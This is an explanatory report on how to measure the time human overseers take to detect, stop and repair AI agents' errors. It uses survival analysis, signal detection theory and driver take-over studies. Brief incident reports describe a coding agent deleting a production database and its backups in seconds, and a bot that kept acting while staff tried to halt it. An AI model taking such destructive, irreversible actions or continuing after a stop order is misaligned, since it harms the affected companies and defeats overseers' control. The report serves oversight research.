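# Measuring how long people take to notice and reverse errors by AI agents

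## The steps between an agent's error and its reversal

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions toward a goal a person has set, choosing most of the steps itself. It may write and run code, fill in web forms or send payments. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes, and may be a customer who started the agent or an engineer on a monitoring team. After a mistake, some time passes before the overseer notices it, stops the agent and repairs the result. This delay matters because an agent usually keeps working until someone intervenes.

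The interval between an agent's error and its reversal, commonly called "response time", includes several different activities, and a change that shortens one may not shorten the others. Nuclear safety analysts already separate these activities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, needs to judge whether a control-room crew could act in time during an accident. The method in its 2022 report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, includes a timeline for each action the crew must take. The timeline starts with the event, followed by the crew receiving a cue, detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and completing the action. It also marks the point after which the action would no longer help.

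Much the same timeline works for AI agents, with two changes. It starts at the agent's own first wrong action, and it continues after someone stops the agent, because stopping it does not restore the files it deleted or return the money it sent.

### Six points and three durations

The timeline has six points:

1. Error onset: the agent takes its first wrong action. A bad plan that the agent has not yet acted on does not start the clock.
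2. First visible evidence: something appears that the overseer could see, such as an odd total on a screen or a customer's complaint.
3. Noticing: the overseer recognises that something is wrong.
4. Diagnosis and decision: the overseer has understood enough to choose a response.
5. The stop taking effect: the agent's wrong actions cease.
6. Reversal complete: people have undone or repaired the effects as far as they can.

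Three durations are measured from the onset of the error. Detection latency ends when a person notices the error, time to stop ends when the wrong actions cease, and time to correction ends when the reversal is complete. Starting at error onset ensures that any delay before an alarm is included. If an alarm first sounds an hour after the error and the overseer answers it in ten seconds, the detection latency is an hour and ten seconds.

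In an invented example, a billing agent begins to issue wrong refunds, one every 2 seconds. Evidence appears after 60 seconds, and the overseer notices it 240 seconds later. Diagnosis takes 120 seconds, the stop takes another 30 seconds to work, and staff then need three hours to reverse the refunds.

| Point | Time since error onset | Wrong refunds issued |
|---|---|---|
| First visible evidence | 60 seconds | 30 |
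| Noticing | 300 seconds | 150 |
| Diagnosis and decision | 420 seconds | 210 |
| Stop taking effect | 450 seconds | 225 |
| Reversal complete | 3 hours, 7 minutes, 30 seconds | 225, all reversed |

Detection latency is 300 seconds and time to stop is 450. More than half of the refunds, 120 of the 225, went out after the evidence was available but before anyone noticed it. A perfect off-switch would have prevented only the last 15. The customers and the accounts department also have to wait for the repair, which takes up 96 percent of the time to correction.

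Real incidents rarely come with such clear timings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at the AI company OpenAI. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. If those intervals follow one another, the time to stop was at most 2 hours and 48 minutes. The detection latency is harder to determine, because software raised the flag and the reviewer may not have recognised an error on opening the case. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report three lags: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to mitigation. This would be clearly better than reporting one total, though the third lag still combines diagnosis and stopping, and may include repair.

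Any of these steps can fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by what broke down between people and AI systems. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but people had no real chance to act. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed, and in another 42, those affected could not get an effective repair. The collection includes many incidents with chatbots whose users were involved at every turn. Among the 242 incidents in which the system led the work, having no real chance to act was the most common of these four breakdowns, with 54 cases compared with 38 undetected errors. An incident could fall into several groups. The counts also cover only publicly reported incidents, which exclude errors that nobody ever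 found, so they are weak evidence of how common each breakdown is.

The fifth point is when the stop takes effect, not when someone orders it, because an agent can keep acting after the order. In one case from that collection, an Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot sent out field technicians by mistake and kept sending them while staff tried to halt it. The last point includes the qualifier "as far as they can" because full reversal may not be possible. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, and a remedy may be impossible for consequential, irreversible actions. Time to correction then ends with whatever partial repair people manage, such as compensation or an apology.

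### Announced and silent failures

Some errors, called announced failures, trigger an alarm, a failed test or a message. Silent failures produce no such signal. Even when the evidence is in plain view, someone has to look at it and understand what it means.

The difference is mostly in the interval between evidence and noticing. Draft NRC guidance treats the two cases separately when analysts estimate how long a crew will need. Operators can detect a conspicuous alarm in seconds, though other work may delay them. The time to detect a reading without an alarm depends on how often someone checks it. In the billing example, suppose the evidence is a line in a refund ledger that the overseer opens every eight minutes. Even if she spots the problem at first glance, an average of four minutes will pass before she opens the ledger. This delay is the 240 seconds in the table, and it occurs without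 any lapse of attention.

Detection latency is also hard to measure because people can miss an error entirely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and stayed confident when they did. The detection latency for a missed defect is censored, meaning it is known only to exceed the period of observation.

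Outside the laboratory, a silent failure can spread widely. Wang and colleagues describe an access check, written by the coding agent of the company Lovable, whose logic was reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. No step in building or publishing the software caught the error, and more than 170 applications went out with it, which did users far more harm than a crash on the first run would have.

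### Watching live and reviewing finished work

An overseer can watch an agent while it works or come back when it has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. Eight of them wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and return to review the result.

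People who stop watching an agent may miss its errors and find it hard to catch up later. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said that it was hard to go back after missing a point. The agent's record was still available, but it was long and repetitive, and the reviewer had to work out from it what a live observer would have seen.

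Review after the fact also changes the order of the timeline, putting the stop before detection. Suppose the invented billing agent has an hour's work to do and the overseer opens the results only at the end. By then the agent has issued 1,800 wrong refunds and run out of work. Time to stop is one hour, and detection latency is longer. Faster reactions by the overseer could not have prevented any of the refunds, although quicker review would still shorten the time to correction. A short time to stop therefore doesn't prove that oversight was good, because the agent may have stopped only when it finished its work.

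Watching an agent live does not guarantee noticing its errors early either, for reasons that predate AI agents. Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic criticism of this arrangement. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because unused skills decay and someone who has not been running the process lacks a current picture of it. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.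 If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information, the person cannot check them in real time. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

According to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than overseers can meaningfully review them. Theirs is a position paper that draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation. Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents take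 open-ended tasks from ordinary users. Timings from a control room may therefore not apply to an office, but watching something that nearly always works is probably difficult in both. Complacency, the habit of checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, makes the difficulty worse.

### Time budget and safety margin

How fast an overseer must act depends on the harm the failure is about to cause. The time budget runs from the start of the failure to the last moment when anyone can prevent that harm. The safety margin is the part of the budget left when the overseer intervenes, measured here from when the stop takes effect.

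Car engineers use a measure similar to the time budget. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines a "fault tolerant time interval", the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), they commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. Deciding when harm begins is likely to be similarly difficult for an AI agent, whose wrong actions may lead to several harms with different deadlines.

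In the invented example, let the account that pays the refunds hold enough money for 300 of them. After ten minutes it is empty and the company's other payments start to fail. For that harm the time budget is 600 seconds. The stop takes effect at 450, so the safety margin is 150 seconds. (For the customers who received the first wrong refund, the harm had already begun.)

Now suppose the account covers only 60 refunds, which makes the budget 120 seconds. Even an overseer who noticed the evidence the instant it appeared, at 60 seconds, would need another 120 seconds to diagnose the error and 30 to stop the agent. She would finish at 210 seconds, 90 seconds too late.

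A positive margin on paper may also be too thin. The draft NRC guidance compares the time available after the cue with the time the crew needs:

time margin = (time available − time required) / time required

With the larger account, the billing overseer has 540 seconds after the evidence appears and needs 390, a margin of about 38 percent. Under the guidance, a margin of at least 100 percent on the average crew's time is acceptable for actions that follow a written procedure. Analysts must justify a smaller margin or assume that the crew will fail. This caution is reasonable because people tend to underestimate how long complex tasks will take, and an interruption can make a task take 30 to 100 percent longer, not counting the interruption itself. If the billing overseer's task took 40 percent longer, the overseer would run out of time.

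Some failures happen too fast for anyone to notice, understand and stop them. Wang and colleagues include the case of a coding agent, running in the programming tool Cursor, that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Bainbridge had considered similarly fast failures in nuclear plants. She wrote that where a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

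## Recording the times and counting errors nobody finds

To compare an overseer's speed with a time budget, researchers need to record at least when each error began and when the overseer noticed it. The moment of noticing is fairly easy to record, because the overseer can press a button. The onset is harder. Researchers can plant errors at known times, or they can let the agent make its own errors and work out from the logs afterwards when each one began.

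### Planted errors and errors traced through logs

Researchers who plant errors themselves, which is called seeding, know exactly when each error began. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made the steering of a simulated automated car drift at a preset moment and recorded when the driver took over. Because they knew about every failure, they could also count the trials that ended before the driver responded, which made up 14.4 percent of those they analysed. To seed an error by an AI agent, a researcher could replay a recorded run and change one action.

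Seeding covers only errors that somebody thought of planting. Seeded errors also have to occur far more often than a good agent would make them, or the study would take months. But a person who has just found three errors will look harder for a fourth. Mole and colleagues mixed repeated failures with one-off ones to make them less predictable, but their participants still met failures very often. Frequent errors probably make people faster than they would be at work, though low stakes may slow them down.

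Logs contain real errors made under real working conditions, but somebody has to decide where each error began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems back to the earliest step that led to the failure. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the "decisive" mistake, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the origin before the marked mistake in 37 of those 88 runs.

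One run from an earlier collection shows why two careful readers might disagree about when an error began. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the error to the decision to rename the account. Someone who cared only about finding the code might start timing from the misdirected message. Plans are another source of disagreement. In 24 of the 95 failed runs, the error originated in the agent's planning, but a bad plan does not count as error onset until the agent acts on it.

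The gap between an error's origin and its visible symptom can be long. The median origin was 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap was 67 percent of the run. Dating errors from their symptoms will therefore miss most of the delay.

A worse problem is that operating records, like collections of publicly reported incidents, leave out errors that nobody found. Wang, Wen and colleagues could study failed runs because somebody knew the runs had failed. Auditing a random sample of apparently successful runs would uncover some of the missing errors, but auditors miss errors too.

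The times in operating records are often doubtful as well. *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, examined the public incident page of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic. One notice reported unexpected behaviour between 23:00 on one day and 15:45 on the next. The blogger could not tell whether this was the length of the incident or the period in which Cloudflare had detected it. It was also unclear how the time when Cloudflare marked an incident as resolved related to the time when customers stopped having trouble.

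### Survival analysis

Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in an agent's work at the start of a 30-minute session. The overseer finds six, at 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 minutes, and has not found the other four when the session ends.

The six known times have a mean of 8.7 minutes, but this leaves out the errors that were hardest to find. Their times are censored, which means they are known only to exceed 30 minutes. Medical researchers often have censored data because many patients are still well when a study ends. In *A flowgraph model for bladder carcinoma*, 499 of 957 patients had censored times. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) write in *Censoring in Clinical Trials* that censoring rules out the usual ways of calculating an average survival time. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) add in *Survival Analysis Part I* that survival times are usually skewed, with many early events and a few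 late ones. Statisticians developed a set of methods called survival analysis for such data. Here the "event" is detection, and an error "survives" until the overseer notices it.

Let T be the detection latency of an error. The survival curve gives the probability that the error is still undetected at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the rate at which the overseer detects errors that she has not detected so far:

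h(t) = the limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given T ≥ t) / Δt

A hazard of 5 percent per minute means that an error still hidden has about a 5 percent chance of being found in the next minute. The estimated hazard is the number of errors found divided by the total time that errors spent undetected. In the first ten minutes of the session, the overseer found four errors in 78 error-minutes (an error-minute is one error staying hidden for one minute), or 5.1 percent per minute. In the last twenty minutes, she found two in 94 error-minutes, or 2.1 percent per minute. Ten errors are too few to tell whether she was getting tired, had found the easier errors first, or the drop was chance.

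The usual way to estimate the survival curve is the Kaplan-Meier method. Each time the overseer finds an error, the method multiplies the curve's previous value by the share of errors hidden just before that moment that remain hidden afterward.

| Minute | Hidden just before | Found | Share staying hidden | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
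| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.40 |

The Kaplan-Meier median, the first time at which the curve reaches 0.50, is 13 minutes. (The curve stays at exactly 0.50 until minute 21, so some statistical programs would report the midpoint, 17.) The median time for the six found errors alone would be 6.5 minutes, half as long.

A mean can still be reported if it has a stated time limit. The mean restricted to 30 minutes is the area under the survival curve from 0 to 30 minutes, which here is 17.2 minutes. This is the average time an error went undetected during the session, with each of the four missed errors counted as 30 minutes. The average detection latency must be higher, but it cannot be calculated from these data.

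When every error is planted at the start, the Kaplan-Meier method does little more than count, but it becomes necessary when errors begin at different times. If the researcher had planted one of the four missed errors at minute 20, the overseer would have had only ten minutes to find it. That error would count as hidden for its first ten minutes and then leave the calculation. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* gives the general rule that a censored case no longer belongs to the group at risk in the next interval. Five errors instead of six would then be at risk at minute 13, so the curve would fall to 0.48 there and to 0.36 at minute 21. The overseer would still have found six errors out of ten, but the estimated chance of finding an error within 30 minutes would rise from 60 to 64 percent, because the late error would no longer count as a miss over the full 30 minutes.

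This adjustment assumes that the errors that dropped out were as hard to find as those that stayed. The assumption fails if an overseer gives up early on the most confusing runs, or if the agent corrects some of its own mistakes before anyone notices, since those are likely to be the obvious ones. Researchers should count self-corrected errors separately.

### The undetected share

After minute 21 the survival curve in the example stays flat at 0.40. It is tempting to conclude that the overseer would never have found 40 percent of the errors. Statisticians have a model for this kind of situation, the mixture cure model, named after patients whose disease never returns. Written for errors, the formula in *The estimation of long and short term survival time and associated factors* becomes:

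S(t) = u + (1 − u) × F(t)

Here u is the undetected share, the proportion of errors that the overseer never finds, and F(t) is the survival curve of the errors she eventually finds. The model separates how many errors she finds from how long she takes to find them, whereas an average combines the two. A new display might improve only one of them.

Estimating u is difficult. According to *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, the height of the flat part is a good estimate only if observation went on long enough. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* notes that researchers running clinical trials with limited follow-up often treat participants who have not had the event as cured. *No cure for cure models* is more pessimistic, because evidence for a cured group has to come from the end of the curve, where few cases remain and the estimate is least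 precise.

The results for the ten errors fit the assumption that 40 percent would never be found about as well as the assumption that all would be found eventually. If every error can be found, and each hidden one has the same 3.5 percent chance of detection every minute (six found in 172 error-minutes), 35 percent would still be hidden after half an hour, which is close to the 40 percent observed. But only 12 percent would still be hidden after one hour, and under 2 percent after two.

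A study should therefore state the share with its time limit, such as "40 percent undetected at 30 minutes". With four misses out of ten errors, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 74 percent, and that assumes the overseer found each error independently. In practice, one discovery often prompts a search that turns up others. The share can be final, though, if an overseer approves finished work and nobody opens it again. Any errors she missed will then stay undetected unless a customer complains.

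The restricted mean cannot be calculated from operating records, because nobody knows there were ten errors to find. Averaging only the errors that were found can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the overseer gets a better display and also finds two of the four missed errors, at 25 and 28 minutes. The mean for found errors rises from 8.7 to 13.1 minutes, but the restricted mean, which covers all ten errors, falls from 17.2 to 16.5 minutes.

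Security testing shows how much the unfinished cases matter. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, from Cobalt, a firm that sells such tests, reports a mean time to fix of 67 days, but this excludes the 52 percent of weaknesses that customers left unfixed. Survival analysis of all the weaknesses gives a half-life, the time until half are fixed, of 3.2 years, or 104 days for serious ones. Cobalt describes the 52 percent as never fixed, but the overall half-life requires that half eventually be fixed, so some of them were presumably just not fixed yet. These figures measure how long customers took to repair known weaknesses in ordinary software, not how long anyone took to notice them.

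### Why the slowest cases matter most

Suppose each of the ten planted errors causes irreversible harm after ten minutes. The overseer had found only four by then, so the other six would have done their harm even if diagnosing them and stopping the agent took no time. The mean time for the found errors, 8.7 minutes, would wrongly suggest that the overseer was just fast enough. The relevant measure for a time budget is the height of the survival curve at the deadline, which is the share of errors not yet found.

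Slow cases also account for most of the total damage when an agent repeats a wrong action at a steady rate. In the example, the four missed errors make up 120 of the 172 error-minutes, or 70 percent.

*Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) describes the same effect in outages of online services. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a service whose median outage lasts 30 minutes and where one outage in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. Assuming a lognormal distribution (the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve), the mean is just over an hour. But customers are more likely to run into a long outage because it goes on for longer, so the average outage a customer runs into lasts about six hours. Since customers arrive partway through, their average remaining wait is about three hours, by the formula E[X²] / (2E[X]), where X is the length of an outage and E means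 the average. In this distribution, only about 5 percent of outages last more than four hours, but they make up 37 percent of the downtime. Brooker chose the lognormal for convenience and does not consider it an especially good description of real outages.

Averages can also miss a change that mainly affects slow responses. Mole and colleagues cite earlier research on drivers asked to take over, in which some conditions barely changed the typical reaction time but had comparatively large effects on the extremes. They recommend studying the whole distribution. Analysts sometimes leave out extreme values to get a steadier average, but doing so here would discard the data that matter most for safety.

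### False alarms and wrong interventions

An overseer who stops the agent at random can look very good if researchers measure only speed. Suppose she stops it once every ten minutes on average, without looking at the screen, and the researcher counts any stop after the onset as a detection. Her median latency would be 6.9 minutes, and she would be credited with finding 95 percent of errors within half an hour. The attentive overseer in the example had a median of 13 minutes and found 60 percent. Researchers need to check that the person could say what was wrong and count how often people stopped an agent that was working correctly.

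Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, provides the bookkeeping. When the agent has made an error, the overseer either flags it (a hit) or does not (a miss). When the agent has acted correctly, she either flags it anyway (a false alarm) or lets it pass (a correct rejection). The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together make it possible to separate her ability to tell good actions from bad ones from her willingness to raise an alarm. The standard measure of the first is called d′ ("d-prime"):

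d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing.

Suppose the agent in the 30-minute session also took 90 correct actions, and the overseer flagged 9 of them. With a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, her d′ is 1.53. A second overseer finds eight of the ten errors but also flags 22 of the 90 correct actions, which gives him the same d′. He is no better at telling errors from correct actions, but he objects more readily. Whether that is desirable depends on how much harm missed errors and needless interruptions do. If a missed error could empty a bank account, 13 extra false alarms may be worth accepting.

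False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. If only 10 actions in 10,000 are wrong, the first overseer, at the same rates, would have 6 hits and 999 false alarms. Nobody would keep working that way for long, so she would probably start objecting less often, and her hit rate would fall.

Speed also trades off against accuracy within a single decision. In some models of driving that Mole and colleagues discuss, the driver responds once enough evidence of an error has built up. A driver who needs less evidence responds sooner but more often reacts to a harmless wobble. So a faster group of overseers may have better information, or may just be acting on less evidence. Telling which requires their false-alarm rates as well as their latencies.

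Few timing experiments are set up to measure how often people intervene when there is no error. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5 percent of trials in which the driver took over before the failure began, which was reasonable for their purpose, and they reported the number. But every trial contained some steering error, so the experiment could not show how often drivers would take over from a car that steered properly throughout.

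Wrong interventions need their own count. An overseer can notice a real error but respond badly, perhaps by reversing the wrong payment. This is a hit in signal detection theory, and the latency may be short, but the response doesn't help the customer.

### The case against mean time to repair

Companies that run online services have timed their responses to failures for years. Many summarise the results as mean time to repair (MTTR), where the R can also stand for recovery or resolution. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* traces the measure to factories, where the same equipment broke down in much the same way and took a predictable time to fix. Software failures vary far more, and MTTR has drawn heavy criticism for not accounting for this variation.

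The best-known criticism of MTTR comes from Google's *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). In it, Davidovič used simulations to test whether MTTR could show a known improvement. The data came from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). Each simulation divided the incidents into two groups, shortened those in one group and compared the means. MTTR got worse in 38, 40 and 20 percent of the simulations for the three companies, even though the incidents had been shortened, according to figures quoted in FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*. The chance of seeing a gain of at least 15 minutes was 49, 50 and 64 percent.

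MTTR can rise even when outages get shorter, because a few very long incidents swing the mean by more than the improvement does. Brooker's distribution has a mean of 69 minutes and a standard deviation of about 142. If a company cuts every outage by 10 percent, the true mean falls by 7 minutes. With 100 outages before the change and 100 after, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 19 minutes, so the company has roughly a 36 percent chance of seeing MTTR rise. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, it would need about 2,100 outages in each period.

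Courtney Nash repeated the exercise with the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of software incident reports. The first VOID report, based on 1,803 incident reports, had already concluded in 2021 that the mean represents such skewed data poorly, according to ITOps Times. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes the later simulation, which used about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR got longer about a third of the time even though the incidents had become shorter. Using the median did not solve the problem. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable signal, and even that signal sometimes showed a change in the wrong direction.

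By its 2022 report, the database had grown to nearly 10,000 incidents, and Verica, the company behind it, called for retiring MTTR. Verica also found no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. One company's average looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident that consisted of updating some logs. Nash would rather companies study individual incidents closely and count things like near misses and the number of teams involved.

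Defenders of timing have mostly stopped using the mean, but they still record individual times. Kitchen Soap's *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, an older post in favour of MTTR, now opens with a 2017 correction saying that the individual times matter and that averaging them makes no sense. *Incident Metrics*, from the software company GitLab, keeps the name MTTR but defines it as the median over 30 days. GitLab also tracks the share of serious incidents that staff bring under control within 30 minutes and the number that take more than 60. In *How to measure DevOps mean time to recovery (MTTR)*, Fenton defends rough averages for industry surveys, where people choose from categories such as "less than one hour" and "one day to one week", but recommends that teams trying to improve plot every incident.

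Surfing Complexity goes further than Nash and argues that no summary of this kind can work. Its post about Cloudflare plots 591 incidents from 2025 on a control chart, a factory tool that flags values outside the normal range. Most incidents were short, but several were far outside the limits, and the longest lasted about 18 days. The blogger concludes that the process is fundamentally unpredictable and the mean useless. This is too strong, because a stable process with a long tail would also occasionally produce points outside the limits, and one could still predict what share of its incidents will last more than an hour. The post is right that a mean from a few dozen incidents predicts very little.

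The criticism applies fully to companies that want to track their overseers' average response time to AI agents' errors from month to month. It applies less to seeded experiments, where the researcher chooses how many errors to plant and can give both groups the same ones. The finding about severity probably does not apply to an agent that repeats one harmful action. VOID mixes thousands of unrelated failures, including minor ones that took a long time to resolve, whereas a billing agent that sends a wrong refund every two seconds does more damage the longer it runs.

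### The minimum a study should report

A reader can judge a claim about how fast people catch an agent's errors only if the study gives:

- the number of errors, how the researchers planted or found them, and the rule for dating their onset (for logs, also how often two annotators working separately agreed);
- the event that stopped the clock, whether noticing, the stop taking effect or the completed repair;
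- how long each error was open to detection, and how many were still undetected at the end, with a confidence interval;
- the survival curve or all the individual times, along with the median and a high percentile such as the 90th, or a statement that the curve never got that far;
- the share of errors still running when the time budget ran out, if the harm has a known deadline;
- the number of correct actions the overseer saw, the false alarms among them, and the wrong interventions;
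- how many people took part, how often errors occurred, whether participants expected them, and whether they watched live or reviewed finished work.

In the invented session, one overseer watched live for ten errors planted at the start among 90 correct actions. She had found six when observation ended at 30 minutes, leaving 40 percent undetected (95 percent interval 12 to 74). The median detection latency was 13 minutes, and the 90th percentile was more than 30 minutes. She also flagged nine correct actions by mistake.

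## How quickly drivers respond when automation fails

Research on cars has produced the largest body of measured response times to failing automation. A driver whose car steers and brakes by itself is in much the same position as someone overseeing an AI agent. Both have little to do until the automation fails, and then may have only seconds to act. None of the experiments involved AI agents doing office or software work, so their figures cannot be assumed to apply there.

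Most of these experiments measure take-over time. It runs from when the car signals the driver to take over (a take-over request), or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. After a silent failure, take-over time is roughly the same as time to stop, because control usually passes to the driver as soon as they respond. After a take-over request, it leaves out the time the car took to detect the problem.

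### The average take-over time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean take-over times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the take-over request was a 60-second countdown, so drivers did not need to respond quickly.

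All but 34 of the 520 means come from drivers who received a take-over request, so the 2.72-second figure mostly describes responses to announced failures. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which keeps other differences between experiments out of the result.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in mean take-over time |
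|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | Not holding one | +1.33 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second take-over | First take-over | −1.00 second |
| Take-over request | No request | −0.58 seconds |
| Request with sound | Visual request only | −1.41 seconds |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is largely physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request.

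Response times need to be compared within a study, as the effect of warnings shows. When the same experiment tested drivers with and without a request to take over, the request made them faster. Across all 520 means, however, drivers who received a request took longer on average (2.75 seconds) than those who received none (2.40 seconds). Experiments without a request mostly used cars whose drivers had to watch the road throughout, while experiments with one often let drivers read or play games.

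Drivers respond one second faster on their second take-over, and this affects almost every figure in this field. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from drivers who had already practised. A driver facing a failure for the first time in months will probably be slower than these averages suggest.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages are also too low because they leave out drivers who never reacted. The researchers therefore decline to say what time budget would be safe. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages contain very little information about those.

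### Why people take longer when they have longer

The largest increase in the table comes from a longer time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how much time cars should give drivers to take over. An earlier preprint version (Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the budgets that different researchers tested beside the take-over times they measured. An experiment by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) has one of the widest ranges.

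| Time budget | Mean take-over time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Drivers who had 11 seconds to take over responded 1.4 seconds later than drivers who had three, so most of the extra eight seconds remained as a safety margin. Take-over time did not rise further as the time available increased from 11 to 15 seconds.

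Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to, as the traffic psychologist Summala did for ordinary braking. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and shifts into a better driving position before taking the wheel. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference between younger and older drivers. Simple reactions slow with age, but this will hardly affect response times if few drivers are responding as fast as they can.

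Take-over time therefore partly reflects the deadline the experimenter set. A short time can even be a bad sign, because drivers in urgent situations sometimes respond quickly but brake or steer too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers would do better to give drivers enough time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and should not necessarily aim for a low mean take-over time.

Response times also vary more when their average is longer. Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation for 397 conditions, and the correlation between the two was 0.82. Two experiments listed in the 2025 preprint show how this can affect the slowest responses. Young drivers with no other task, in an urgent situation and light traffic, had a mean of 2.58 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. Young drivers who were reading, in a situation without urgency, had a mean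 of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If both sets of times are lognormal, one driver in a hundred would take more than 5.6 seconds in the first case and more than 9.6 in the second, a difference of four seconds when the means differ by only one.

### Silent steering failures

A driver who gets no warning has to notice the failure as well as respond to it. The most detailed measurements come from the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues. They recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, and excluded one who kept moving the wheel while the automation was driving. The other 19 each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds in a simulator with no traffic. The car followed a bend at about 18 miles per hour until the planted steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

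Mole and colleagues described each failure by its time budget, which is how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. The budgets ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. Since the failures began at least five seconds into a 15-second trial, a driver could let the mildest ones run to the end of the trial without leaving the road. Mole and colleagues kept the resulting censored trials in the analysis.

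The safety margin at take-over rose with the budget along a nearly straight line (all times in seconds):

margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × budget

The response time is whatever part of the budget the driver used up:

response time = budget − margin = 0.64 × budget − 0.33

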